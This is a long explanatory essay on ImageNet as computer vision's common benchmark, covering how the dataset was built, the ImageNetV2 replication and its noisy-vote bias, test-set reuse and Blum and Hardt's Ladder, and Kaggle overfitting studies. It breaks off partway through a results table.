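# What later critiques of ImageNet showed about building a field around one benchmark, and what alignment research should expect from its own

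## How ImageNet became the common test of computer vision

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million photographs, grouped by the objects they show. Computer scientists at Princeton University introduced it in 2009, and from 2010 to 2017 an annual contest used part of it to compare programs that name the object in a picture. The contest made ImageNet the main benchmark of computer vision, the field that tries to get machines to interpret images. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that many groups use to compare their models (here, programs that learn a task from examples). For most of the 2010s, the usual way to show that a new method of image recognition worked was to raise the accuracy score on ImageNet.

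From 2019 on, critics measured the drawbacks of using ImageNet as the field's common test. Their findings matter outside vision because alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, now relies on its own shared tests.

Benchmarks are older than ImageNet. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives much of the credit for them to David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers had long split their data into training and test sets, but now everybody reused the same datasets to compare results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the authority and money to make common tasks with common scoring the norm in AI. It lists four components of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation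 parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. ImageNet had all four, at a larger scale than anyone had tried.

### Building the database

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". WordNet has around 80,000 noun groups, and Deng and colleagues planned to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of them.

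The photographs came from image search engines. For each category, the team searched for every WordNet synonym, then added a word from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more images. Only about one search result in ten matched its category, so the team gathered more than 10,000 candidates per category and paid people to remove those that didn't match.

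Those people worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw a set of candidate images and the definition of one category, with a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained an object of that category. Workers only confirmed or rejected a name that the search query had already proposed; they were not asked to say what a picture showed. This made sense because no one can keep thousands of categories in mind while looking at a photograph. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) is otherwise critical of the labels, but credits this design with making human judgements possible on a task that a naive interface could not handle.

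Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed depended on how hard the category was. At least ten workers first judged a sample of images from the category, which let the team estimate how far to trust a given pattern of votes. Two yes votes and no objection meant a 97 percent chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Voting on the remaining images continued until the estimate passed a threshold. The whole effort eventually took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries, according to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

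Deng and colleagues had an independent group check the labels in 80 randomly chosen categories and reported that 99.7 percent of the images were labeled correctly. That is an impressive figure for crowd work, but an image passed if it contained the proposed object. The check did not measure whether another category would describe the picture better or whether other objects were just as prominent.

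### The 1,000-class challenge and its scores

By August 2014 the full database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account of the contest. Researchers who quote "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always mean accuracy on a much smaller subset, the contest's 1,000 categories. The organisers chose these so that none was a parent of another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "husky". In the first year they drew categories at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, which brought the breeds to 120 of the 1,000 categories, and the list stayed the same after that.

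The 2012 version, which became the standard, has three parts. Models learn from the training set of 1,281,167 images. Developers use the validation set of 50,000 images to compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. The test set of 100,000 images is for the final evaluation. The sets are kept separate because a large model can memorise its training images, which makes its accuracy on them a poor guide to its accuracy on new photographs.

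In practice, researchers used the validation set as the test set. Recht and colleagues explain that the organisers never released the labels of the 2012 test images. Teams had to send their answers to a server, which limited submissions to stop people from tuning their models to the test. The validation labels were public, and anyone could compute a score on them as often as they liked, so most papers reported validation accuracy. Researchers were then using the same 50,000 images both to choose a model and to grade it, which the three-way split was meant to prevent.

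There are two common ways to score an answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess matches the given label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among its first five guesses. The organisers preferred the second because each image has only one label. If a picture contains a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry", a model has no way to know which of the two to name, and five guesses let it name both. Formally, for N images with labels C_i and guesses c_i1 to c_i5,

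top-5 error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d(c_ij, C_i),

where d is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. Taking the minimum over j means that one match is enough. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried top-1 error, and a third measure that punished confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two dogs. All three put the contestants in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used top-5 alone. Later research papers often lead with top-1, and the two are easy to mix up: the best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 83 percent on one and 96 percent on the other.

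### AlexNet and what followed

The systems that won the first two contests computed hand-designed features of an image, such as summaries of its edges and textures, and passed them to a fairly simple classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now usually called AlexNet. Such a network passes an image through many layers of simple numerical operations and learns their settings from the training data, so nobody has to design the features. AlexNet had 60 million of these settings and was trained on graphics processors.

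AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. (Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3 percent, but that figure comes from an entry that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures.) The previous year's winner had an error of 25.8 percent, so the best of the older methods performed about the same as the year before, while AlexNet's error was almost ten points lower. The comparison across years is slightly inexact because of the new dog breeds.

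| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues. The last two are from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5 percent.

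The field quickly switched to deep networks. AlexNet was the only one in the 2012 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet, and that almost all teams did in 2014. The contest also grew, with 24 teams in 2013 compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how the field changed, treats 2013 as the first year of the deep learning era.

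Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but few people took up the method. They attribute the greater effect of this result partly to the size of the ImageNet contest. PASCAL VOC, the established contest at the time, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet's had 1,000 categories and well over a million images. A win on that scale persuaded people that deep learning would work on other problems too.

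Dotan and Milli describe this with an idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that in normal periods a science relies on a "paradigm", one function of which is "to supply puzzles for scientists to solve" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). He used the word loosely. In a very broad sense, it covers a field's theories, values and goals together, which Kuhn later preferred to call a "disciplinary matrix" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The narrowest sense, and the useful one here, is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that a research community accepts as a model of good work, then copies and extends.

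AlexNet on ImageNet fits that description well. The problem and the solution were both definite. Others copied it almost at once, and several teams in the 2013 contest cited Krizhevsky's paper as the basis of their entries. They also extended it, first with deeper networks on the same images and then with similar networks on other tasks. Dotan and Milli acknowledge that the fit is looser in one respect. Kuhn was writing about natural sciences, where a paradigm includes a theory of how the world works, and a type of model is not such a theory.

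More contentiously, Dotan and Milli infer that ImageNet could not show by itself that deep learning was better than its rivals, because the success of deep learning had changed what "better" meant. Krizhevsky and his co-authors had written that their results would improve simply with faster processors and bigger datasets. Researchers accepted this and increasingly judged methods with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep networks. The inference seems right about the choice of task but too strong about the contest. Every team in 2012 had access to the same training images, and a ten-point margin on a task that older methods had dominated is real evidence that deep learning was better at that task, though not evidence of how much the task should count.

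### What a common test bought, and what it put at risk

The most obvious benefit was that results became comparable. Before there was a shared benchmark, two groups using different datasets could both report success, and nobody could tell whose method was better. Once everyone trained on the same images and was scored by the same rule, a difference in score was much more likely to reflect a difference in method.

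Feedback was also quick, because a group with a new idea could score it on the validation set without waiting for the next contest. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes how the software that grew up around ImageNet made each experiment easier than the last. It also describes the common shortcut of testing designs on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories, and scaling up only the promising ones.

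The field also had a goal that everyone understood, which helped change researchers' minds about neural networks, whose reputation was poor before 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that overcoming this stigma required striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood, and that without such benchmarks acceptance might have come many years later or not at all. No one can test this by rerunning history, but a field that had mostly ignored deep networks adopted them within about two years of a single contest, and it is hard to see what else would have moved it so quickly.

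The standard worry about any such target is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the most quoted version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

As a warning this is useful, but it does not specify what goes wrong. A shared test like ImageNet can mislead the people who rely on it in at least five ways, and they need different evidence and different remedies:

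- Reused examples. If researchers keep choosing models by their scores on the same 50,000 images, they may end up with models that suit those images in particular. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on newly collected photographs, though a fall alone does not prove that reuse was the cause.
- Wrong labels. A model can lose credit for a correct answer, or gain it by learning the habits of the labelling process.
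- Unrepresentative content. What people upload and search engines return is a skewed sample of what a camera might see.
- Unexamined categories. WordNet's nouns included offensive words for people, which came into the full database along with the huskies and the whippets. An accuracy score takes the list of categories as given.
- Distorted incentives. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with AI evaluation, cites an argument by Koch and Peterson: when a record score is the only route to a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to refine a method that already works.

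## What happened when the ImageNet test set was collected again

For seven years researchers had chosen models by their scores on the same 50,000 validation images. The natural check was to score those models on images that nobody had used to choose models. A second test set, set aside in 2012 and kept hidden, would have been ideal, but Recht and colleagues knew of none. They instead repeated the original collection procedure as closely as its documentation allowed, and in 2019 published ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 new images.

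They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10. Experiments on that dataset take little compute, so researchers had probably tuned their models to its test images even more than to ImageNet's.

### Three possible reasons for a lower score

A repeated collection is harder to interpret than a hidden test set, because the new images may differ from the old ones in ways nobody intended. Recht and colleagues therefore split any change in score into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution behind it, meaning the endless supply of images that the original procedure could have produced. S′ and D′ are the same things for the new collection, and L is a model's error rate. Then

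L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The algebra is trivial, since L_D and L_D′ cancel, but each bracket has its own cause. (L counts errors, so a fall in accuracy makes the left side negative.)

- The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, is the advantage a model has on the particular old test images over other images from the same supply. Adaptive overfitting, where people pick models in the light of earlier results on those images, makes this gap larger.
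- The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, arises if the two procedures produce systematically different images.
- The generalization gap, L_D′ − L_S′, is the luck of the draw in the new sample.

The drop in accuracy is too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and the 99.99 percent interval extends at most two.

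The other two gaps are hard to separate for any single model, because either could cause an 11-point drop. Comparing early and later models helps. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same validation images, so if adaptive overfitting had built up, they should have lost more accuracy than the early ones.

### How the team chose the new images

Almost all of the original validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team also searched Flickr, using each category's WordNet synonyms as queries. They looked for photographs taken and uploaded in the year after July 11, 2012, when the 2012 contest data had just been released, and extended the period to two years for categories with too few images. They didn't search the original period, though doing so would have avoided any change over time, because the best pictures from it might already be in ImageNet. They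 sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ordering might have relied on a model trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidate images.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then did a task copied from the original one, in which they viewed grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a proposed category. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it, so an image ticked by seven of ten workers has a frequency of 0.7.

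The team also hid at least six of the old validation images in every grid, so that the same people judged old and new images and the team could try to match the two. It did this because the ImageNet publications didn't give the exact agreement thresholds for each category, and it couldn't rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012.

The team did the matching one category at a time, because some categories are much easier to recognise than others. Nearly everyone recognises an African elephant, but many workers confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. For each category, the team sorted the old images into five ranges of selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 30 percent of the old images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, three of the ten new ones would come from that range.

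Finally, the authors looked at every image themselves, removed errors and near-duplicates, and drew replacements, repeating this 33 times. At one point about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original, so they replaced some. The review raised a standard network's accuracy by about four points, so it can't have caused the drop. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus, Explainability and Confident Learning* (2021) still proposed 292 label corrections and 524 removals among the 10,000 images. The finished set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old validation images, so if anything it looked slightly easier.

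### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues ran 67 models on both the original and new test sets. The oldest used Fisher vectors, a leading method before deep networks, and the newest were the best networks of 2018. Top-1 accuracy on the original set ranged from 21 to 83 percent.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
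| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (largest) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

Almost all the networks lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, about the level of the 2013 contest winner, so on this measure the drop was as large as five years of progress.

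The ranking of the 67 models hardly changed. None moved more than five places, and the same four led both lists. Those four scored within about 0.1 points of each other on the new images, so their order means very little. Someone choosing the better of two networks would nearly always have made the same choice with the old validation set as with the new one, at least when the networks were more than a point or so apart.

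Among the deep networks the relationship was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

ResNet-152 scored 78.3 on the old images. The formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7 for the new ones, and the model scored 67.0. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19.

CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, but with a steeper line, whose slope was 1.69. The team took 2,000 new test images from the same larger collection as the originals and matched them by keyword as well as by category. The best of 34 models dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 percent and the worst from 83.3 to 67.9. Several simple explanations did not account for the drop. About 8 percent of the old test images were near-duplicates of training images, but this could explain at most one point. Retuning a network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3 to 85.8. Nine graduate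 students also labeled the images that were hardest for the models in each set, and on average did slightly better on the new ones. That experiment was small, but it gave no sign that the new images were worse.

### What the slope rules out

If researchers had increasingly been fitting their models to the particular validation images, part of each new gain would not have carried over to other images. A network that was ten points better on the old set would have been, say, six points better on the new one, and the line would have had a slope below 1. In the extreme case, accuracy on the new set would have levelled off while accuracy on the old set kept rising.

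On the fitted line, a model that scores 70 percent on the old images scores 57.5 percent on the new ones, and a model that scores 80 percent scores 68.6. A ten-point gain on the old images therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new ones, which is strong evidence against overfitting that grew over time. Recht and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that the models researchers compared were too similar for them to overfit the test images much.

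"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" acknowledges that one form of adaptive overfitting remains possible. If reuse of the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, say five points, all of them would lose five points on new images, and the slope and ranking would not change. A proper test of this would need new images from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

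But one of their side experiments helps show whether ResNet-50's design owed some of its score to the particular validation images. They trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time moving the validation images into the training data and holding out a different 50,000 training images as the test set. If the design did depend on the validation images, the network should have done worse on the held-out ones. Its top-5 accuracy on them was between 92.55 and 92.62 percent, compared with 92.5 on the validation set and 84.7 on ImageNetV2. Designers also tune networks to fit the training images well, so the held-out images are not completely fresh either. Still, it now looks unlikely that tuning to the validation images raised every model's score by a large constant amount, and most of the drop on ImageNetV2 probably came from the distribution gap.

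### How much depends on choosing the images

The team showed how large a distribution gap can be by building two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. They changed only the rule for choosing ten images per category and checked the labels by hand each time. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the old validation set, in percentage points.

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Top-1 change | Top-5 change |
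| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the old images' frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Draw from images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Take the ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Average top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between the strictest and loosest selection rules. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and best networks after AlexNet, excluding two small networks built to match AlexNet's accuracy. The labels in all three sets are essentially correct, and a benchmark builder could have defended any of the three rules. An accuracy of 83 percent on ImageNet therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how selective the people who chose the images were.

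To show how a change in the images could lower every score and keep the order, Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

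accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to an accuracy puts it on what statisticians call the probit scale. On that scale, a classifier's accuracies on two test sets with different μ and σ lie on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new) = u × Φ⁻¹(old) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The authors present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation, but it fits well, even in its simplest version. Suppose the new images are harder on average and equally varied, so that u = 1 and every classifier shifts by the same v. ResNet-152 goes from 0.78 to 0.44 on the probit scale, a shift of −0.34. The same shift predicts 42.9 percent for AlexNet (measured: 44.0), 72.8 for PNASNet (72.2) and 23.4 for the largest Fisher vector model (24.1). The straight-line formula fitted to the networks would put that last model at 18.8.

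By this calculation, the uniform shift produces a slope of about 1.13 between AlexNet and PNASNet, even though it assumes no model is more robust than another. A good model loses fewer points because most images are far from the limit of its skill. A slope above 1 therefore need not mean that more accurate models are also more robust, which is how Recht and colleagues interpret it. Their argument against growing overfitting still holds, because overfitting would have pulled the slope below what difficulty alone predicts.

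### The correction for noisy votes

The drop of almost 12 points in accuracy was still puzzling, because the team had matched the old and new test sets on selection frequency, which predicted accuracy very well. Even within the same range of selection frequency, models did worse on the new images than on the old ones, by about 20 points in the middle ranges and 5 to 10 at the ends.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop in accuracy came from how the new images were matched to the originals. Their analogy uses a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. To find fair coins that "match" the rigged ones, you flip every coin ten times and keep those with ten heads. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. Its record is identical to a rigged coin's, but it still has an even chance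 of landing tails on the next flip.

Each image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it, and ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of it. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, so a Flickr image with eight votes out of ten was more likely to be a mediocre one that got lucky than an excellent one that got unlucky. The old validation images had already passed a quality screen, so those with eight votes were more often good images that got unlucky. Matching images by vote count therefore tended to pair a good old image with a slightly worse new one. The averages of 0.71 and 0.73 could not show this, because the new images' average was calculated from the same votes used to select them.

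Their toy model shows how the size of the problem depends on the number of workers. Let the true frequencies in the raw pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and let those of the target (the old validation set) follow Beta(α + 1, β). With perfect knowledge of each image's true frequency s, the right procedure would accept images in proportion to s. With only n votes per image, the chance of acceptance turns out to be proportional to ns + α. The extra α is the same for good and bad images, so it lets in a share of the pool unfiltered. The resulting replica is a mixture:

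replica = n/(n + α + β) × target + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × raw pool.

With ten workers and α = β = 2, the replica is 10/14 intended distribution and 4/14 raw pool. In this example, the average frequency is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in the intended distribution, so it is 0.57 in the replica. Forty workers would raise the intended distribution's share to 40/44, or 91 percent, but no finite number of workers removes the bias entirely.

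To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues collected forty new votes per image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The old images averaged 85.2 percent and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7, so the new set, which had appeared to be two points ahead, was 4.5 points behind. Both figures are much higher than in 2019, probably because this team screened its workers and paid them more. The workers didn't know which images were old and which were new, so these changes should not have affected the difference much.

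The bias also shows up in the 2019 votes. When the team repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect with noisier estimates. When they used half of the votes to choose images and the other half to measure selection frequency, the average selection frequency fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

They then estimated what accuracy would have been on new images with the same true frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the forty votes cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from forty votes are still noisy, so they applied the jackknife, a standard technique that recomputes an estimate with one worker left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the remaining bias. This reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A third method fitted explicit curves to the true frequencies and gave a gap of 3.6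 points, plus or minus 1.5.

On their best estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from images that were harder than intended. The exact figure depends on the choice of curves, but even the crudest of the three methods removes half of the gap. The original explanation, that models do worse on slightly harder images, fits these results fairly well. The more alarming reading, that models lost 12 points on images just as easy as the old ones, no longer holds.

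The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 (in their set of models) to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The slope is no longer clearly above 1, so growing overfitting is possible again. It would have to be very mild, because even at the bottom of that range, a ten-point gain on the old images would bring a 9.2-point gain on the new ones.

### What might explain the rest

Engstrom and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining 3.6 points is further bias of the same kind. Their model treats all workers as alike, but some people tick more boxes than others whatever the picture. Workers' idea of a good example may also have changed between the two projects. The old images would then be easier, because they passed the standards of both periods and the new ones passed only the later standards. The rest could be a real difference between the two sets of photographs or the constant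 form of adaptive overfitting, and the researchers can't distinguish these with their data.

People who label carefully do not find the new set harder. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five trained people on all 1,000 categories, using labels that allowed several correct answers per image. The humans were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 categories of objects, human accuracy was 4 percent above the best model on the old images and 10 percent above it on the new ones. This is compatible with the noisy-votes explanation if selection frequency measures how obvious a picture is at a glance, because a trained person can take time over an awkward picture and still get it right. But it does mean that the new images are harder for models and hurried crowd workers, not for people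 in general, and that the drop reflects a real weakness of the models.

A more radical explanation is that much of the drop is a scoring error, because top-1 accuracy accepts only one label even when a picture shows several objects. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48 percent of ImageNetV2 images and 16 percent of the original ones. They scored 315 models on both sets. The models' accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the usual rule and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted, with 78 models losing less than one point under the second rule.

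However, the two sets of labels come from different projects. Those for the old images come from Beyer and colleagues, and those for the new ones from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), earlier work by Anzaku's group. If the second project accepted extra labels more readily, models had more ways to be right on ImageNetV2, and the gap would shrink for that reason alone. When Shankar and colleagues labeled a sample from both sets themselves, they found several valid labels on 30.0 percent of the old images and 34.4 percent of the new ones, a much smaller difference. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that some gap remains even between images with the same number of labels. Extra objects probably explain part of the drop, but workers may also be less likely to tick a cluttered picture, so this part may overlap with the noisy-votes effect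 and the two should not be added together.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) conjectures that the later dates of the ImageNetV2 photographs also contributed to the drop. Any shift caused by the dates is probably small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) measured how much underlying accuracy varied among 1,000 trained copies of one network. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for the old validation set and 0.071 for ImageNetV2, but 0.257 for a test set of sketches, which differ obviously from the training photographs.

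These studies cannot isolate the adaptivity gap because they all compare two separate collections. Recht and colleagues recommend that future benchmark makers reserve an extra test set from the original collection and keep it hidden for several years.

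## Why years of reusing one test set did little harm, and when reuse does

Later ImageNet models kept nearly all of their lead over earlier ones on newly collected photographs, so years of choosing models on the same 50,000 images seem to have done little harm. Statistical theory allows for much more harm. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues founded in 2015, studies what happens when people choose each new question based on earlier answers from the same data. Dwork and colleagues warned that machine learning researchers, who build on one another's published models, were in effect training on the test set.

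### What a test set can guarantee

The easy case is a group of models that researchers fix before anyone sees a test score. A model's true accuracy is the share of images it would get right in an endless supply from the same source, and its test accuracy is an estimate of this from n images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε to 2 exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate chances. This step, the union bound, gives

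P(at least one of k estimates is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n).

For 95 percent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 50,000 images and one model, the logarithm is ln 40, or 3.69, and ε is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. For 10,000 models ε is 1.1 points, and for a billion it is only 1.6, because ε depends on k through a logarithm. If the field had chosen all its models in 2012, before scoring any of them, overfitting to the validation set would be a minor concern.

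But researchers look at scores before they design the next model. That model then depends on the test images, through the scores, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad this can get with an attack on a contest that has yes-or-no labels. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that nobody can truly do better than 50 percent. The attacker proceeds as follows:

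1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random, and note their scores.
2. Discard every sheet that scored below 50 percent.
3. For each image, take the answer that most of the remaining sheets give.
4. Submit the result.

On 50,000 images, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so the sheets kept after step 2 average about 50.18 percent. Each sheet is barely better than chance on the test set, but a majority vote combines the small advantages of thousands of sheets. By a rough calculation, 10,000 random sheets are enough for a final score of about 60 percent, and a million are enough for 99 percent. On new images, the final answers would still be right half the time. The attacker never looked at an image and used the scores only for the last submission.

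In general, with k submissions and n test examples, the error from this attack grows like √(k/n), while the error for models fixed in advance grows like √(log k / n). Under the attack, the test set becomes useless once k is comparable to n.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a rule for what a contest organiser should publish. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and scores each submission privately. If a submission's error is lower than the best so far by more than η, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the old record. An attacker who submits sheets of random answers that score 50.2 percent and 49.8 percent then sees the same result for both and can't tell which to keep.

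To see why this works, count what a contestant can learn. An error rate lies between 0 and 1 and each record lowers it by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η records, however many submissions there are. Everything the contestant knows about the test set is in the timing and size of those records. A contestant with a fixed strategy would submit one particular model after each possible history, so the number of models that could ever turn up is no larger than the number of histories. After t submissions, this is at most 2 to the power B, where

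B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η).

The organiser can apply the union bound to all of these models. A larger step means fewer histories but coarser scores. With the step size that best balances the two, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This guarantee is weak for a test set of ImageNet's size. With 50,000 images and a step of four points, the theorem limits the error to roughly 10 points for 10,000 submissions, which is about as much damage as the attack does without any protection. The benefit is that the limit grows slowly. For a million submissions it is about 11 points, while the unprotected leaderboard would score coin flips at 99 percent.

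The Ladder also performs better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 coin-flip labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size and an attack adapted to it. The published score was off by no more than the best score among k random answer sheets would be. Each record is harder to beat by chance than the last, so k random sheets set only about log k records. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on judging photographs, and the rankings were almost the same as with exact scores.

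The Ladder gives an accurate figure only for the best model so far. It needs this restriction because, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method can accurately score every model once there are many more than n² adaptively chosen ones.

Nobody ran ImageNet this way. With the validation labels public, researchers had everything they needed for the majority-vote attack.

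### How much overfitting happens in practice

ImageNetV2 is imperfect evidence on reuse because its images also differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to reuse. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides a cleaner test. Contestants submit answers for the whole test set, and during the contest the site publishes their scores on the public part of it. Scores on the private part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. Kaggle splits the test set at random, so a difference between the public and private scores is due to either chance or overfitting.

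In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, public and private scores rose together almost one for one, and the private scores did not level off. The exception was a contest on robots detecting surfaces, whose organisers confirmed that the split between public and private data was not properly random.

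The most striking case is a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, or more than seven submissions per example. A determined attacker could have reached nearly any public score. Yet the top tenth of submissions scored slightly better on the private part than on the public one. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the best submissions lost only about one point of accuracy on the private part. Top submissions had larger gaps between public and private scores in a contest with 90 public examples and in one whose brain recordings came from only seven people.

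The team also compared the gaps with those a random split would produce. Most of the popular contests had more large gaps than expected, especially among the top submissions. So some overfitting probably occurred, although mistakes shared by many submissions could produce a similar pattern. In test sets with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Unlike ImageNet researchers, Kaggle contestants know that a hidden test set will decide the prize, so they gain nothing by inflating their public scores.

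A more direct approach is to tune on the test set, which is normally forbidden, and measure the effect. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples. The researchers used five small benchmarks with eight network designs each. For every design they made 30 random splits of the data, and on every split they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, for 36,000 models in all. They then picked the best of each 30 twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its test score. They measured overfitting as the difference in test accuracy between the two picks.

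| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on test data (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Runs with no gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
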